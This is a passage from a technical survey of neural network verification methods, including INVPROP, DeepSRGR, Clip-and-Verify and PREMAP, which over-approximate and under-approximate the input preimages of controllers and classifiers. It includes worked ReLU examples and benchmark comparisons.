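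The goal of this test is to prove that a drone starting about five units from the obstacle's centre never hits it, so a smaller box is useful only if the larger one could not prove this. Rober and colleagues had already used backward analysis to certify the safety of a system with six state variables. INVPROP's advance is that it needs no partitions. This could matter more in systems with more state variables, where a uniform grid with five divisions per variable quickly becomes impossible.

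### Shapes that half-spaces cannot capture

In two dimensions, 40 evenly spaced directions describe almost any convex shape well. A regular 40-sided polygon around a circle has only 0.2 per cent more area than the circle. The number of directions needed for similar coverage grows very quickly with dimension. In higher dimensions, Kotha and colleagues expect INVPROP to work best with boxes, which need only two half-spaces per dimension, and poorly with shapes such as spheres. However, boxes may be far from tight. The smallest box around a ball has 1.27 times the ball's volume in two dimensions, 12 times in six and about 400 times in ten. Kotha and colleagues suggest choosing directions to suit each application but leave open how to do so.

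Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, attribute the limited scale of provable methods to the problem's #P-hardness, and offer statistical guarantees instead of proofs. INVPROP's bounds are provable but looser. On a large network, it can return a valid set after a fixed number of steps, but the set may be too large to be useful.

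Tightening does not help when the preimage has several separate parts. For the absolute-value network with $y\ge1$, even the integer program returns the whole domain, because the intersection of its half-spaces is always convex.

Kotha and colleagues deal with this by splitting the input box along one coordinate, running INVPROP on each part and taking the union of the results, which need not be convex. Input splitting also narrows the hidden bounds in each part, which reduces the relaxation error. It brought the largest gains among the kinds of branching they considered, but they warn that their strategy might not scale to high-dimensional inputs. PREMAP, which Zhang and colleagues developed at about the same time, relies on splitting from the start.

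## Using output constraints to verify robustness and out-of-distribution detection

A robustness check tests whether small changes to an input, such as slightly different pixel values in an image, can change a classifier's answer. Let the box $C$ contain all permitted versions of the image, and let $g(x)$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of one wrong class. The wrong class cannot outscore the correct class if $g(x)>0$ throughout $C$ or, equivalently, if the preimage of $g\le 0$ within $C$ is empty. Methods that bound preimages can therefore also help verify robustness.

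The proof works by contradiction. Assume that $C$ contains a misclassified input, add $g(x)\le 0$ as an output constraint, and tighten every bound in the network under it. If the constraints become contradictory, $C$ contains no misclassified input.

### Why a false assumption gives a valid proof

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1:

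$$y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+2.5),\qquad g=y_2-y_1.$$

The second neuron is always active. The first neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so its upper line is $(x_1-x_2)/2+1$, and therefore $g(x)\ge 0.5x_1+1.5x_2+1.5$. At $(-1,-1)$ this bound is −0.5, so the forward check is inconclusive, although the true minimum of $g$ is 0.5.

Suppose $g(x)\le 0$ for some input. The lower bound on $g$ must then also be zero or negative, which means $x_1+3x_2\le-3$. Only a small triangle of the square satisfies this, with corners $(-1,-1)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(-1,-\tfrac23)$. Inside it, $x_1-x_2$ lies between $-\tfrac13$ and 1, so the first neuron's upper line becomes $0.75(x_1-x_2)+0.25$. The new bound is $g(x)\ge 0.25x_1+1.75x_2+2.25$, and the right-hand side is at least 0.25 everywhere in the square. A misclassified input would need a margin of both at most 0 and at least 0.25,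 so no input in the square is misclassified.

The argument is sound because each bound only has to hold for misclassified inputs. The initial bounds hold for every input in $C$, including any misclassified ones. Each later round combines the previous bounds with the output constraint, which misclassified inputs satisfy by definition, so the new bounds hold for them too. If no values satisfy the final bounds, $C$ contains no misclassified inputs.

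Correctly classified inputs may violate the new bounds. At $(1,-1)$, for example, the first neuron outputs 2, but its new upper line gives only 1.75. The check therefore proves that the margin is positive over the whole square but not how large it is, so 0.25 is not a proven minimum.

If a misclassified input exists, the bounds never contradict each other, so the check ends without a proof. It may still leave a smaller region to search for the counterexample.

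### DeepSRGR and its linear programs

DeepSRGR, a tool by Yang and colleagues, finds the tighter limits with linear programming. It starts from DeepPoly, which bounds neurons by linear functions much as CROWN does. For each input and each unstable neuron, it solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest values compatible with the relaxed network and the output constraint. DeepPoly then runs again with the new limits, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

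A classifier of handwritten digits has nine wrong classes for each image. Linear inequalities that must all hold at once cannot express "at least one wrong class outscores the correct one", so DeepSRGR tests one wrong class at a time. Once it has ruled a class out, it adds that fact as a constraint in the remaining tests.

DeepSRGR can also replace $g(x)\le 0$ with the stronger condition $g(x)=0$. Since the network is continuous and classifies the original image correctly, any straight path from that image to a misclassified input passes through a point where the correct class ties with a wrong one for the highest score. Ruling out these ties is therefore enough to rule out misclassification.

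Yang and colleagues tested 50 images of handwritten digits from MNIST on each of four networks, with perturbations chosen to be hard to verify. DeepPoly alone verified 72 of the 200 cases, and DeepSRGR verified 127. The output constraint may not account for all of the improvement, because the linear programs also use both lower lines of each ReLU at once, whereas DeepPoly can use only one.

The linear programs made DeepSRGR slow. Its average time per image ranged from 13 minutes on the smallest network to two and a half hours on the largest, and one image took 17 hours. On the smallest network, 15 images remained unverified after five rounds. Allowing 20 rounds verified only two of them, and allowing 50 verified no others.

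### INVPROP in a faster verifier

INVPROP needs no such solver, and Kotha and colleagues added it to α,β-CROWN. This open-source verifier combines CROWN's bounds with branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into parts and keeps splitting any that remain undecided. In the example above, INVPROP can reach the same limits on $x_1-x_2$ as the linear programs, using $\gamma=\tfrac23$ for the lower limit and $\gamma=2$ for the upper.

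The table gives the number of images verified out of 50 and the average time.

| Hidden layers × neurons | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 35 in 781 s | 45 in 7.4 s | 45 in 6.4 s |
| 6 × 100 | 31 in 1,689 s | 38 in 6.7 s | 39 in 8.7 s |
| 6 × 200 | 25 in 6,178 s | 29 in 5.4 s | 30 in 1.0 s |
| 9 × 200 | 36 in 8,960 s | 37 in 3.2 s | 40 in 1.9 s |

The DeepSRGR column uses the counts from Yang and colleagues, who report 25 for the 6 × 200 network. Kotha and colleagues list 31 for the same entry. If 31 is correct, the older DeepSRGR did better on that network than either version of α,β-CROWN.

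INVPROP raised the number of verified images slightly, from 149 to 154. α,β-CROWN had already overtaken DeepSRGR without any output constraint, so most of the progress since 2020 came from faster bounds and branching. Branching also tightens the hidden-layer bounds, which probably leaves less for the output constraint to improve. However, some of the 51 images that α,β-CROWN did not verify may really be misclassifiable, and no method could verify those. Kotha and colleagues do not report how many, so the five additional images may be a larger share of those that could be verified than they seem.

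INVPROP cut the average time by about four fifths on the 6 × 200 network but increased it on the 6 × 100 network. If the averages cover only verified images, one additional verified image that took 85 seconds would explain the whole increase.

A larger test used a YOLO object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 input values, taken from the 2023 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. In this test, an input counts as harmful only if several output inequalities all hold, so INVPROP can use all of them as constraints at once.

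α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, verified 348 of the benchmark's 464 cases within four seconds each, without tightening any hidden bounds. It verified 48 of the other 116 and timed out on the remaining 68 after five minutes each. Kotha and colleagues then applied the output constraint to only the last two hidden layers, which sped up almost all of the solvable cases. It also verified 6 of the 68 cases that had timed out, leaving 62 unresolved and raising the share verified across the whole benchmark from 85.3 to 86.6 per cent.

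### Shrinking the input set

Two methods from 2025 use the output constraint mainly to discard inputs that are already proven safe. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) represents sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points $c+G\beta$, where each entry of $\beta$ ranges from −1 to 1, so it is the projection, or shadow, of a cube of $\beta$ values.

As the set passes through the network, $c$ and $G$ change but the entries of $\beta$ keep their meaning. Each relaxed neuron adds a new entry for its approximation error. If $\varepsilon$ collects these errors, the input and the enclosed output are

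$$x=c_x+G_x\beta,\qquad y=c_y+G_y\beta+E\varepsilon.$$

Suppose that the unsafe outputs satisfy $Ay\le b$. Substituting for $y$ and allowing the errors to take their most permissive values gives

$$AG_y\beta\;\le\;b-Ac_y+|AE|\mathbf 1,$$

where $|AE|\mathbf 1$ adds up the absolute values in each row of $AE$. This inequality restricts $\beta$, and therefore $x$, without excluding any unsafe input. It is thus an over-approximation of the unsafe preimage, and the next round can start from the smaller set. In the two-neuron example, the inequality is again $x_1+3x_2\le-3$. Putting a box around the resulting triangle and repeating the calculation proves robustness.

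Koller and colleagues apply this refinement after each split in a branch-and-bound search. It cut the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and from 4,402 to 1,529 on safenlp, a set of sentence classifiers. These averages cover only the cases that the tool solved both with and without refinement. Each iteration took longer, but the longest verification time fell by 54 per cent on ACAS Xu and 38 per cent on safenlp.

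Refinement did not change the share of ACAS Xu cases solved, but it raised the share on safenlp from 80.8 to 89.2 per cent. Most of that gain came from 77 more counterexamples, with only 13 more proofs. This is unsurprising, because refinement keeps the part of the input set that contains every counterexample. α,β-CROWN had solved all the safenlp cases at the 2024 competition, although it ran on a server with more graphics memory than the laptop that Koller and colleagues used. Their experiment is good evidence that refinement improves their verifier, but it doesn't show that the verifier outperforms the best one.

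*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) shrinks the input box inside α,β-CROWN, using a bound the verifier has already computed. Misclassified inputs have $g(x)\le 0$, so when CROWN finds $a^\top x+c\le g(x)$, they must also satisfy $a^\top x+c\le 0$. Verifiers normally use this bound only to decide whether to split a region again. *Clip-and-Verify* also uses it to remove the part of the region already proven safe.

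Their faster version, relaxed clipping, computes the smallest box around the remaining inputs. With one inequality, a short formula gives the new bound for each coordinate. In the two-neuron example, setting $x_2=-1$ in $0.5x_1+1.5x_2+1.5\le0$ gives $x_1\le0$, and setting $x_1=-1$ gives $x_2\le-\tfrac23$. The verifier then evaluates its saved linear bounds for the hidden neurons over the smaller box. For one network, this took 0.3 seconds per region, whereas propagating all the bounds again could take 10 seconds.

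Complete clipping applies the inequality to each hidden neuron separately, so it keeps relations between inputs that a box loses. For a neuron with lower bound $p^\top x+q$, it minimises this function over the box subject to $a^\top x+c\le0$. As in INVPROP, a multiplier moves the constraint into the objective. With one constraint, the method finds the best multiplier exactly by sorting the points where a coefficient of $x$ changes sign. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

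Both kinds of clipping use the output constraint only as an inequality on the input, whereas INVPROP propagates it to each hidden neuron. Clipping therefore has no effect on the deeper absolute-value network in the previous section, while INVPROP tightens the bounds on a hidden neuron.

Zhou and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with and without clipping on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input region. The relaxed version in this table clips after each split.

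| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Subproblems, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million | 1.53 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| lsnc | 142 million | 5.33 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| nn4sys | 4.44 million | 2.14 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96 per cent of the subproblems on lsnc but reduced the time by only about a quarter. On nn4sys, it halved the subproblems but took almost twice as long. Clipping verified one additional case on ACAS Xu and no additional cases on the other two benchmarks, so its main benefit there was speed.

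The benefit was clearer on two harder problems, proving that controllers for a planar quadrotor keep it stable over a large range of states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN finished neither proof in three days. With complete clipping, it finished the first in 22 hours and the second in 29. With relaxed clipping, it finished the first in 58 hours and ran out of time on the second. Zhou and colleagues also report gains on image classifiers, but those come from constraints that neuron splitting creates.

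### Which inputs still get a confident label

An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, even an out-of-distribution input, which is unlike anything in its training data. One remedy is to add an "abstain" output and train the network to select it for unfamiliar inputs. Kotha and colleagues used INVPROP to find which inputs such a network still labels with confidence.

They trained a small network on two clusters of points in the plane. To produce examples for the abstain class, they sampled points at random and discarded any that were too close to the training data. Let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be the scores of the two clusters and $y_2$ the score for abstaining. The set of interest is the preimage of

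$$\max(y_0,y_1)\ge y_2.$$

This condition holds if either cluster's score is high enough, so it describes a union and not a polytope. Kotha and colleagues make it linear by adding a ReLU layer, since $\max(y_0,y_1)=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_0-y_1)+y_1$. The scores $y_1$ and $y_2$ also have to pass through this layer unchanged, so the network shifts them by their lower limits $M_1$ and $M_2$, as in the control experiments. The new neurons are

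$$h_0=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_0-y_1),\qquad h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1-M_1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2-M_2),$$

and the condition becomes the single linear inequality

$$(h_2+M_2)-h_0-(h_1+M_1)\le 0.$$

The rewriting is exact. Of the three new neurons, only $h_0$ may need relaxing, because the other two are always active. A stricter definition of confidence would require a larger gap between the scores, which would change only the constant. One could also bound the preimages of $y_0\ge y_2$ and $y_1\ge y_2$ separately and take their union, much as DeepSRGR handles wrong classes one at a time.

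The experiment used 40 half-planes and compared INVPROP with the exact mixed-integer program from the previous section.

| Method | Input regions | Volume ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | 1 | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP | 1 | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP | 4 | 1.14 | 12.0 s |

The mixed-integer program has no relaxation error, so its 47 per cent excess comes almost entirely from enclosing a non-convex set in one convex polygon. INVPROP's relaxation makes the polygon another three times larger. Splitting the plane into four quadrants reduces both errors, and the union of INVPROP's four polygons fits better than the mixed-integer program's single polygon and takes less than a hundredth of the time to compute. But Kotha and colleagues did not run the mixed-integer program on the four quadrants, where it would have been at least as tight as INVPROP, so the comparison shows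 the benefit of splitting as much as the benefit of INVPROP.

In two dimensions, plotting the network's outputs on a fine grid already shows well where it is confident. The over-approximation also proves that no confident region, however small, lies outside the computed set. This proof covers inputs chosen by an adversary, whereas developers usually test such detectors only on known examples of unfamiliar data. It applies only within the chosen input domain, and someone still has to judge whether the computed set matches the region where familiar data lie, which is easy to see from the plot in this example.

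This would be hard to extend to images, which would need far more half-spaces and regions, and nobody could inspect a plot of the result. Kotha and colleagues call the experiment a simple proof of concept.

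## Splitting the input region to approximate a preimage, 2023 to 2025

In the out-of-distribution example, INVPROP's four polygons fitted the confident region better than an exact solver's single polygon. Dividing a plane into quadrants is easy, but with eight inputs, where to cut is much less obvious. The algorithm in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) centers on this choice. It repeatedly divides the input box where the current approximation seems worst and fits a separate polytope to the preimage in each part.

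The 2023 version computed under-approximations and covered over-approximations only in a remark. PREMAP, the extended version published in a journal in 2025, computes both. Huan Zhang, one of INVPROP's authors, joined the team for the extended version.

### Two polytopes from one relaxation

When $K$ inequalities $g_j(x)\ge0$ define the output set, linear relaxation gives an upper bound $\overline g_j$ and a lower bound $\underline g_j$ on each $g_j$ over a box. As described in the first section, the inputs in the box with every $\overline g_j(x)\ge0$ over-approximate the part of the preimage in that box, and those with every $\underline g_j(x)\ge0$ under-approximate it.

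For lot 1 in the parking network, the upper bounds from the first section enclose an area of about 1.39. The lower bounds include $-4.12x_1+x_2+2.98\ge0$ and $0.33x_1-x_2+0.63\ge0$, which leave a polygon with area about 0.64. The true region has area 1 and lies between the two.

PREMAP uses only $K$ inequalities per box besides the box's own bounds, whereas INVPROP can bound a preimage in any number of directions. For example, the absolute-value network on $[-2,2]$ with $y\le1$ has $K=1$, so PREMAP can use $x\le1$ or $x\ge-1$ but not both. Its best over-approximation has length 3, while the preimage has length 2. INVPROP uses one half-space for each end and gets exactly $[-1,1]$. PREMAP gets the same result once it splits the interval at 0, because the network is linear on each side.

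### Good and bad cuts

Some cuts do not tighten the approximation. For $y\ge1$ on $[-2,2]$, a cut at 0 gives the exact preimage, as shown in the first section, but a cut at 1 rules out no inputs. All of $[1,2]$ belongs to the preimage. On $[-2,1]$ both neurons are still unstable, with upper lines $(x+2)/3$ and $(2-2x)/3$. Their sum is $(4-x)/3$, which is at least 1 throughout $[-2,1]$, so the relaxation keeps the whole interval.

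For an under-approximation, however, the cut at 1 is ideal. The network is linear on $[1,2]$, so the lower bound certifies that whole interval. On $[-2,1]$, the lower lines 0 and $-x$ certify $[-2,-1]$, which is the rest of the preimage.

Zhang and colleagues always cut a box at the midpoint of one coordinate. If the domain is $[-2,4]$, the first cut is at 1 and does not improve the over-approximation. The next cut divides $[-2,1]$ at $-0.5$. On $[-2,-0.5]$ the network is linear, and the bound keeps only $[-2,-1]$. On $[-0.5,1]$ the upper bound is $(x+2)/3$, which reaches 1 only at $x=1$. The two cuts make the over-approximation exact, although neither is at 0.

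### The search

Zhang and colleagues keep all the boxes in a queue and refine them as follows.

1. Fit one polytope to the preimage in the whole input box.
2. Take the box whose polytope differs most in volume from the exact preimage inside it.
3. Try a cut at the midpoint of each coordinate, compute polytopes for both halves, and keep the coordinate with the best score.
4. Adjust the relaxation slopes in the two halves, then put both halves in the queue.
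5. Go back to step 2 until the total volume reaches a target or the number of cuts reaches a limit.

The algorithm estimates the volumes from random samples. For an over-approximation, a sample adds to a box's gap if it satisfies the polytope's inequalities but the network maps it outside the output set. After the first cut of $[-2,4]$, for example, the gap is 2 on $[-2,1]$ and 0 on $[1,4]$, so the algorithm spends no more time on $[1,4]$.

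A common rule is to cut the longest side, but this can waste many cuts. Suppose the network computes $|x_1|$ and ignores $x_2$, and the region is $[-2,2]\times[-10,10]$. The rule halves $x_2$ three times in every box before it cuts $x_1$, producing eight boxes without tightening the approximation. A rule that compares the volumes resulting from each possible cut would choose $x_1$ first.

The 2023 version scored each coordinate by the sampled volume of the two new polytopes. According to Zhang and colleagues, this often fails early on, when the under-approximation may be empty whichever coordinate the algorithm cuts. Every coordinate then scores zero, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

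Over-approximations have a similar problem. Let the network again compute $|x_1|$ with $y\ge1$, but on $[-2,4]\times[0,1]$. Cutting either coordinate leaves the approximation's volume unchanged, although reaching the exact answer requires a cut in $x_1$.

PREMAP replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth score that also depends on how far each sample is from satisfying or violating the inequalities. In this example, a cut in $x_1$ lowers the average score from 0.87 to 0.70, while a cut in $x_2$ leaves it at 0.87. PREMAP cuts $x_1$ because a lower score is better for an over-approximation.

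In tests on three controllers, the smooth score reduced the number of polytopes in over-approximations by 51 per cent on average and the time by 50 per cent. For under-approximations, the reductions were 44 and 51 per cent. The results published in the two papers show a less consistent improvement. For one under-approximation of a moon lander's controller, the number of polytopes fell from 159 in 2023 to 67 in 2025. But for the smallest region of a controller that balances a pole, it rose from 8 to 25, and the time rose from 8.9 to 13.3 seconds. Other settings may also have changed between the papers, so the direct tests are better evidence of the smooth score's effect.

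### Optimising for volume

The same smoothing allows PREMAP to adjust the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient descent. A sample lies in the over-approximation if the smallest of $\overline g_1,\dots,\overline g_K$ is non-negative. A count of such samples has no useful gradient, because a small change in the slopes usually moves no sample across the border. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with the sigmoid $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, and the minimum with the smooth function $-\log\sum_j e^{-\overline g_j}$, known as log-sum-exp. Together these simplify to

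$$\widehat{\mathrm{vol}}=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(C)}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{-\overline g_j(x_n)}},$$

where $C$ is now the current box and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are random samples from it. A sample that satisfies every inequality by a wide margin contributes almost 1, and a sample that clearly violates even one contributes almost 0. PREMAP minimises this quantity for an over-approximation. For an under-approximation, it uses the lower bounds $\underline g_j$ and maximises.

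Robustness verifiers instead choose the slopes that give the best bound at the worst point in the box. For the absolute-value network on $[-2,2]$ with $y\le1$, those are the equal slopes that ruled out nothing in the first section. The slopes $\alpha_1=1,\ \alpha_2=0$ do better on the volume objective and remove a quarter of the interval. They lower the smooth estimate, as a share of the interval's length, from 0.73 with equal slopes to 0.68. In the parking example, this kind of optimisation reduces the area from about 1.54 to the 1.39 reported earlier.

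The smooth estimate only approximates the real volume. Multiplying an output inequality by ten, for instance, doesn't change the output set but makes the sigmoid much steeper, so the optimiser may choose different slopes for the same problem.

### Why the search can stop at any time

The boxes in the queue always cover the whole input region, so every input in the preimage lies in one of them and satisfies that box's upper bounds, which are valid for any slopes between 0 and 1. The union of the polytopes therefore contains the whole preimage after any number of cuts. This makes the method an anytime algorithm, meaning it can stop early and still return a valid answer.

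Random sampling affects only which box to cut, which coordinate to cut along, and which slopes to use, so an unlucky sample can slow the search or loosen the result but cannot exclude a dangerous input. The boxes overlap only along their walls, so one can add up the volumes of the polytopes to help measure the share of inputs that satisfy a property.

Not every cut is certain to improve the result. Zhang and colleagues prove that a cut never shrinks an under-approximation if one leaves out the random optimisation of the slopes, but elsewhere in the paper they caution that tighter bounds within a box do not guarantee a better total volume. For an over-approximation, one can simply keep the old inequalities along with the new ones. Both are valid in the smaller box, so the set cannot grow.

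Sampling affects the reported volume ratios and the decision to stop. If the dangerous inputs make up a millionth of the region, there is a 99 per cent chance that 10,000 random samples all miss them. If they all miss, the estimated preimage volume is zero and a target such as "at most 1.1 times the exact volume" is meaningless, but the over-approximation is still valid.

### Parking lots and aircraft

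Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with INVPROP on the parking task, using a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. They also ran PREMAP on the nine vertical collision avoidance networks from the section on exact preimages. PREMAP stopped once the estimated volume ratio was at most 1.10 for an over-approximation or at least 0.90 for an under-approximation.

| Task | Method | Over-approximation | Time | Under-approximation | Time |
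|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | INVPROP | 1.059 | 0.84 s | 0.909 | 2.40 s |
| Parking | PREMAP | 1.081 | 1.15 s | 0.945 | 1.12 s |
| Aircraft | PREMAP | 1.041 | 1.05 s | 0.908 | 10.8 s |

On the parking task, INVPROP's over-approximation was slightly tighter and faster to compute. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to INVPROP's use of the output constraint to tighten the hidden-layer bounds, so it needs fewer cuts.

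INVPROP was slower for under-approximations because it does not compute them directly. For each of the other three lots, Zhang and colleagues used it to over-approximate the set of inputs where that lot scores higher than lot 1. They then removed these three sets from the square. The remaining inputs certainly belong to lot 1.

Both methods took seconds, while exact computation had taken almost an hour. But the task suits PREMAP's midpoint cuts unusually well, because the borders between the lots run through the middle of the square. PREMAP needed only three or four polytopes per lot.

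The parking comparison used INVPROP's code from October 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, that version supported only two inputs, so there is no INVPROP result for the aircraft networks, where three inputs vary.

The aircraft results in the table are for the advisory "clear of conflict". PREMAP over-approximated its preimage with a single polytope, while the exact preimage took an average of 131. But the ratio of 1.041 could mean very little, because if the network gives this advisory in 96 per cent of the region, the region itself is an over-approximation with a ratio of 1.04. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much of the region receives this advisory. For another advisory, the over-approximation took as many as 191 polytopes and 108 seconds on one of the networks.

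### Controllers with four and eight inputs

The next tests used three controllers that were too large for exact computation.

- **Cartpole** balances a pole on a moving cart. It has four inputs and two layers of 64 neurons, and the output set is "push left", which takes one inequality.
- **Lunarlander** lands a spacecraft. It has eight inputs and two layers of 64 neurons, and "fire main engine" takes three inequalities.
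- **Dubinsrejoin** steers an aircraft back into formation. It has eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons. The output set requires particular settings of both rudder and throttle, which takes six inequalities.

The targets were looser this time, at 1.25 for over-approximations and 0.75 for under-approximations. Zhang and colleagues widened the range of one input in steps and kept the others fixed. The table gives the narrowest and widest ranges.

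| Controller and varied input | Range | Over: polytopes | Time | Under: polytopes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, angular velocity of the pole | −2 to −1 | 1 | 2.1 s | 25 | 13.3 s |
| | −2 to 0 | 22 | 11.5 s | 66 | 30.6 s |
| Lunarlander, vertical velocity | −1 to 0 | 1 | 2.4 s | 18 | 14.5 s |
| | −4 to 0 | 90 | 72.3 s | 97 | 76.2 s |
| Dubinsrejoin, vertical position | −0.1 to 0.1 | 20 | 18.7 s | 211 | 183 s |
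| | −0.3 to 0.3 | 43 | 41.5 s | 677 | 590 s |

PREMAP reached its target in every case. For under-approximations, the computation required grew roughly in proportion to the width of the varied range. Only one input varied, so this does not show that the method scales linearly with the size of the region in general. Doubling the range of all eight inputs would multiply the volume by 256.

The over-approximations needed fewer polytopes than the under-approximations. Zhang and colleagues explain that the bounds of a box already limit an over-approximation, whereas an under-approximation must also satisfy stricter inequalities inside the box. For example, if a box lies entirely in the preimage, keeping the whole box gives an exact over-approximation without any proof, but using it as an under-approximation requires proving that every input in the box belongs to the preimage.

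The advantage reverses for a box entirely outside the preimage, where an empty polytope is an exact under-approximation but an exact over-approximation requires a proof that no input in the box belongs to the preimage. Dangerous inputs should be rare in safety problems, so most boxes lie outside the preimage. Over-approximating a small unsafe set could therefore be much harder than in these experiments, which cover actions that a controller takes in a chosen region.

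A good under-approximation of the safe inputs also does not guarantee a good over-approximation of the unsafe ones. Suppose that 99 per cent of a region is safe and an under-approximation covers three quarters of the safe part. Any of the remaining inputs might be unsafe, so the over-approximation must include all of them. It then covers about 26 per cent of the region, which gives a volume ratio of about 26 to the unsafe 1 per cent.

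### How the comparison with INVPROP came out

By the time of the journal version, INVPROP was part of auto_LiRPA, an open-source bound propagation library, and could handle more than two inputs and compute under-approximations. Zhang and colleagues ran this version on the same three controllers. The over-approximations compare as follows.

| Controller | Method | Polytopes | Volume ratio | Time |
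|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | INVPROP | 196 | 1.119 | 224.7 s |
| | PREMAP | 8 | 1.242 | 5.8 s |
| Lunarlander | INVPROP | 221 | 1.378 | 358.4 s |
| | PREMAP | 90 | 1.247 | 50.2 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | INVPROP | 205 | 1.876 | 361.2 s |
| | PREMAP | 13 | 1.232 | 8.8 s |

On Lunarlander and Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP was tighter and much faster. On Cartpole it was 39 times faster, but INVPROP's result had half the excess volume. PREMAP stops as soon as it reaches its target of 1.25, so the factor of 39 overstates its speed advantage at equal tightness. Zhang and colleagues do not say how long PREMAP would have taken to reach INVPROP's 1.119.

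INVPROP's runs on Lunarlander and Dubinsrejoin each took within two seconds of six minutes, as did its run for a Dubinsrejoin under-approximation that reached a ratio of only 0.441. These three runs are the only ones in the comparison that missed the targets, which suggests that they hit a time limit. If so, INVPROP would have needed even longer to match PREMAP on those tasks.

PREMAP's developers ran the comparison, and they may have known how to configure their own method better than the baseline. Huan Zhang worked on both methods, which makes a badly configured baseline less likely, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

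Zhang and colleagues attribute PREMAP's lead to its choice of boxes and coordinates. This is plausible, since INVPROP was competitive on the parking task, where a few obvious cuts are enough. But the methods also compute bounds differently. INVPROP repeatedly tightens its hidden-layer bounds using the output constraint, which PREMAP's hidden-layer bounds don't use at all. The experiment changes the bounds and the cuts together, so it cannot show how much each contributes. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining INVPROP's bounds with PREMAP's cuts, which would help separate the two effects.

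When there are few inputs, splitting the input region can replace a lot of bound tightening. For the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ with $1\le y\le1.02$, four rounds of INVPROP still left an interval 1.2 times too long. If PREMAP splits $[-2,2]$ at its midpoint, the upper bound on the left half is $(x+2)/2$, which reaches 1 only at $x=0$. The network is linear on the right half, where the bounds give $[0,0.01]$, so one split is enough to find the exact preimage.

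INVPROP's advantage should be greatest where the output constraint has to tighten the bounds on many hidden layers, as on the ten-step double integrator, where it needed no cuts. PREMAP's experiments cover only single decisions by a controller, so they don't show how it would perform on such a long sequence of decisions.

### Why more inputs and constraints cost more

PREMAP chooses a cut by trying each of the $d$ coordinates. This produces $2d$ boxes with $K$ bounds each, so one choice takes 8 bounds for Cartpole, 48 for Lunarlander and 96 for Dubinsrejoin. A graphics processor can compute these in parallel. In the largest under-approximation runs, Dubinsrejoin took 0.87 seconds per polytope and Cartpole 0.46, although Dubinsrejoin needed 12 times as many bounds per cut and had a wider network.

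Parallel computation is no longer enough when the inputs are images. Choosing a single cut for a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs and nine wrong classes would require computing 14,112 bounds. Zhang and colleagues found that a search of this size can easily exceed the processor's memory.

The number of boxes can also grow quickly with the number of inputs, $d$. Once the bounds show that a box lies entirely inside or outside the preimage, it needs no more cuts. The remaining cuts are along the preimage's border, which has $d-1$ dimensions. Each time the algorithm halves every side of the boxes there, the number of boxes on a smooth border grows by a factor of about $2^{d-1}$, which is 2 for two inputs, 8 for four and 128 for eight. PREMAP can often use fewer boxes, because it can leave unimportant coordinates uncut and its linear bounds can follow a sloping border within a box.

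Each output inequality can add a stretch to the preimage's border, and its bound has its own relaxation error. For Cartpole, which has one inequality, the number of polytopes grew roughly linearly as Zhang and colleagues tightened the target. For Dubinsrejoin, which has six, the number rose much more steeply as the target approached 1. Dubinsrejoin also has more inputs and a larger network, so the extra inequalities are probably only part of the reason.

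Cuts along single coordinates work especially badly when a neuron depends on many inputs. For example, suppose a network computes $|x_1+x_2+\dots+x_8|$ with two ReLUs, where each input ranges from −1 to 1. Halving all eight coordinates produces 256 boxes, and the neurons are stable only in the two boxes where all inputs have the same sign. In the other 254, the sum can have either sign, so both neurons are unstable. A single cut along the plane $x_1+x_2+\dots+x_8=0$ would make them stable everywhere. PREMAP can make such a cut by splitting on the neuron instead of an input, and it relies on this for image classifiers.

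## Splitting on neurons to reach image classifiers, 2023 to 2025

Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would produce $2^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{236}$. Splitting only a few pixels produces fewer boxes but barely tightens the bounds. For example, if a neuron adds up all the pixels with equal weights, halving the range of one pixel narrows the neuron's bounds by one part in 1,568. Ten such cuts produce 1,024 boxes and narrow the bounds by less than 1 per cent.

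For images, Zhang and colleagues therefore split on neurons. The algorithm picks an unstable neuron and divides the region into inputs where the neuron's input $z$ is at least 0 and inputs where $z$ is negative. The ReLU outputs exactly $z$ in the first part and 0 in the second, so the neuron no longer adds relaxation error.

Splitting every unstable neuron would make the network linear in each part and the approximation exact, but it would also require listing exponentially many sign patterns, which made the exact methods impractical. The algorithm can instead stop after a few hundred splits and leave the other neurons relaxed.

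### A dividing surface that bends

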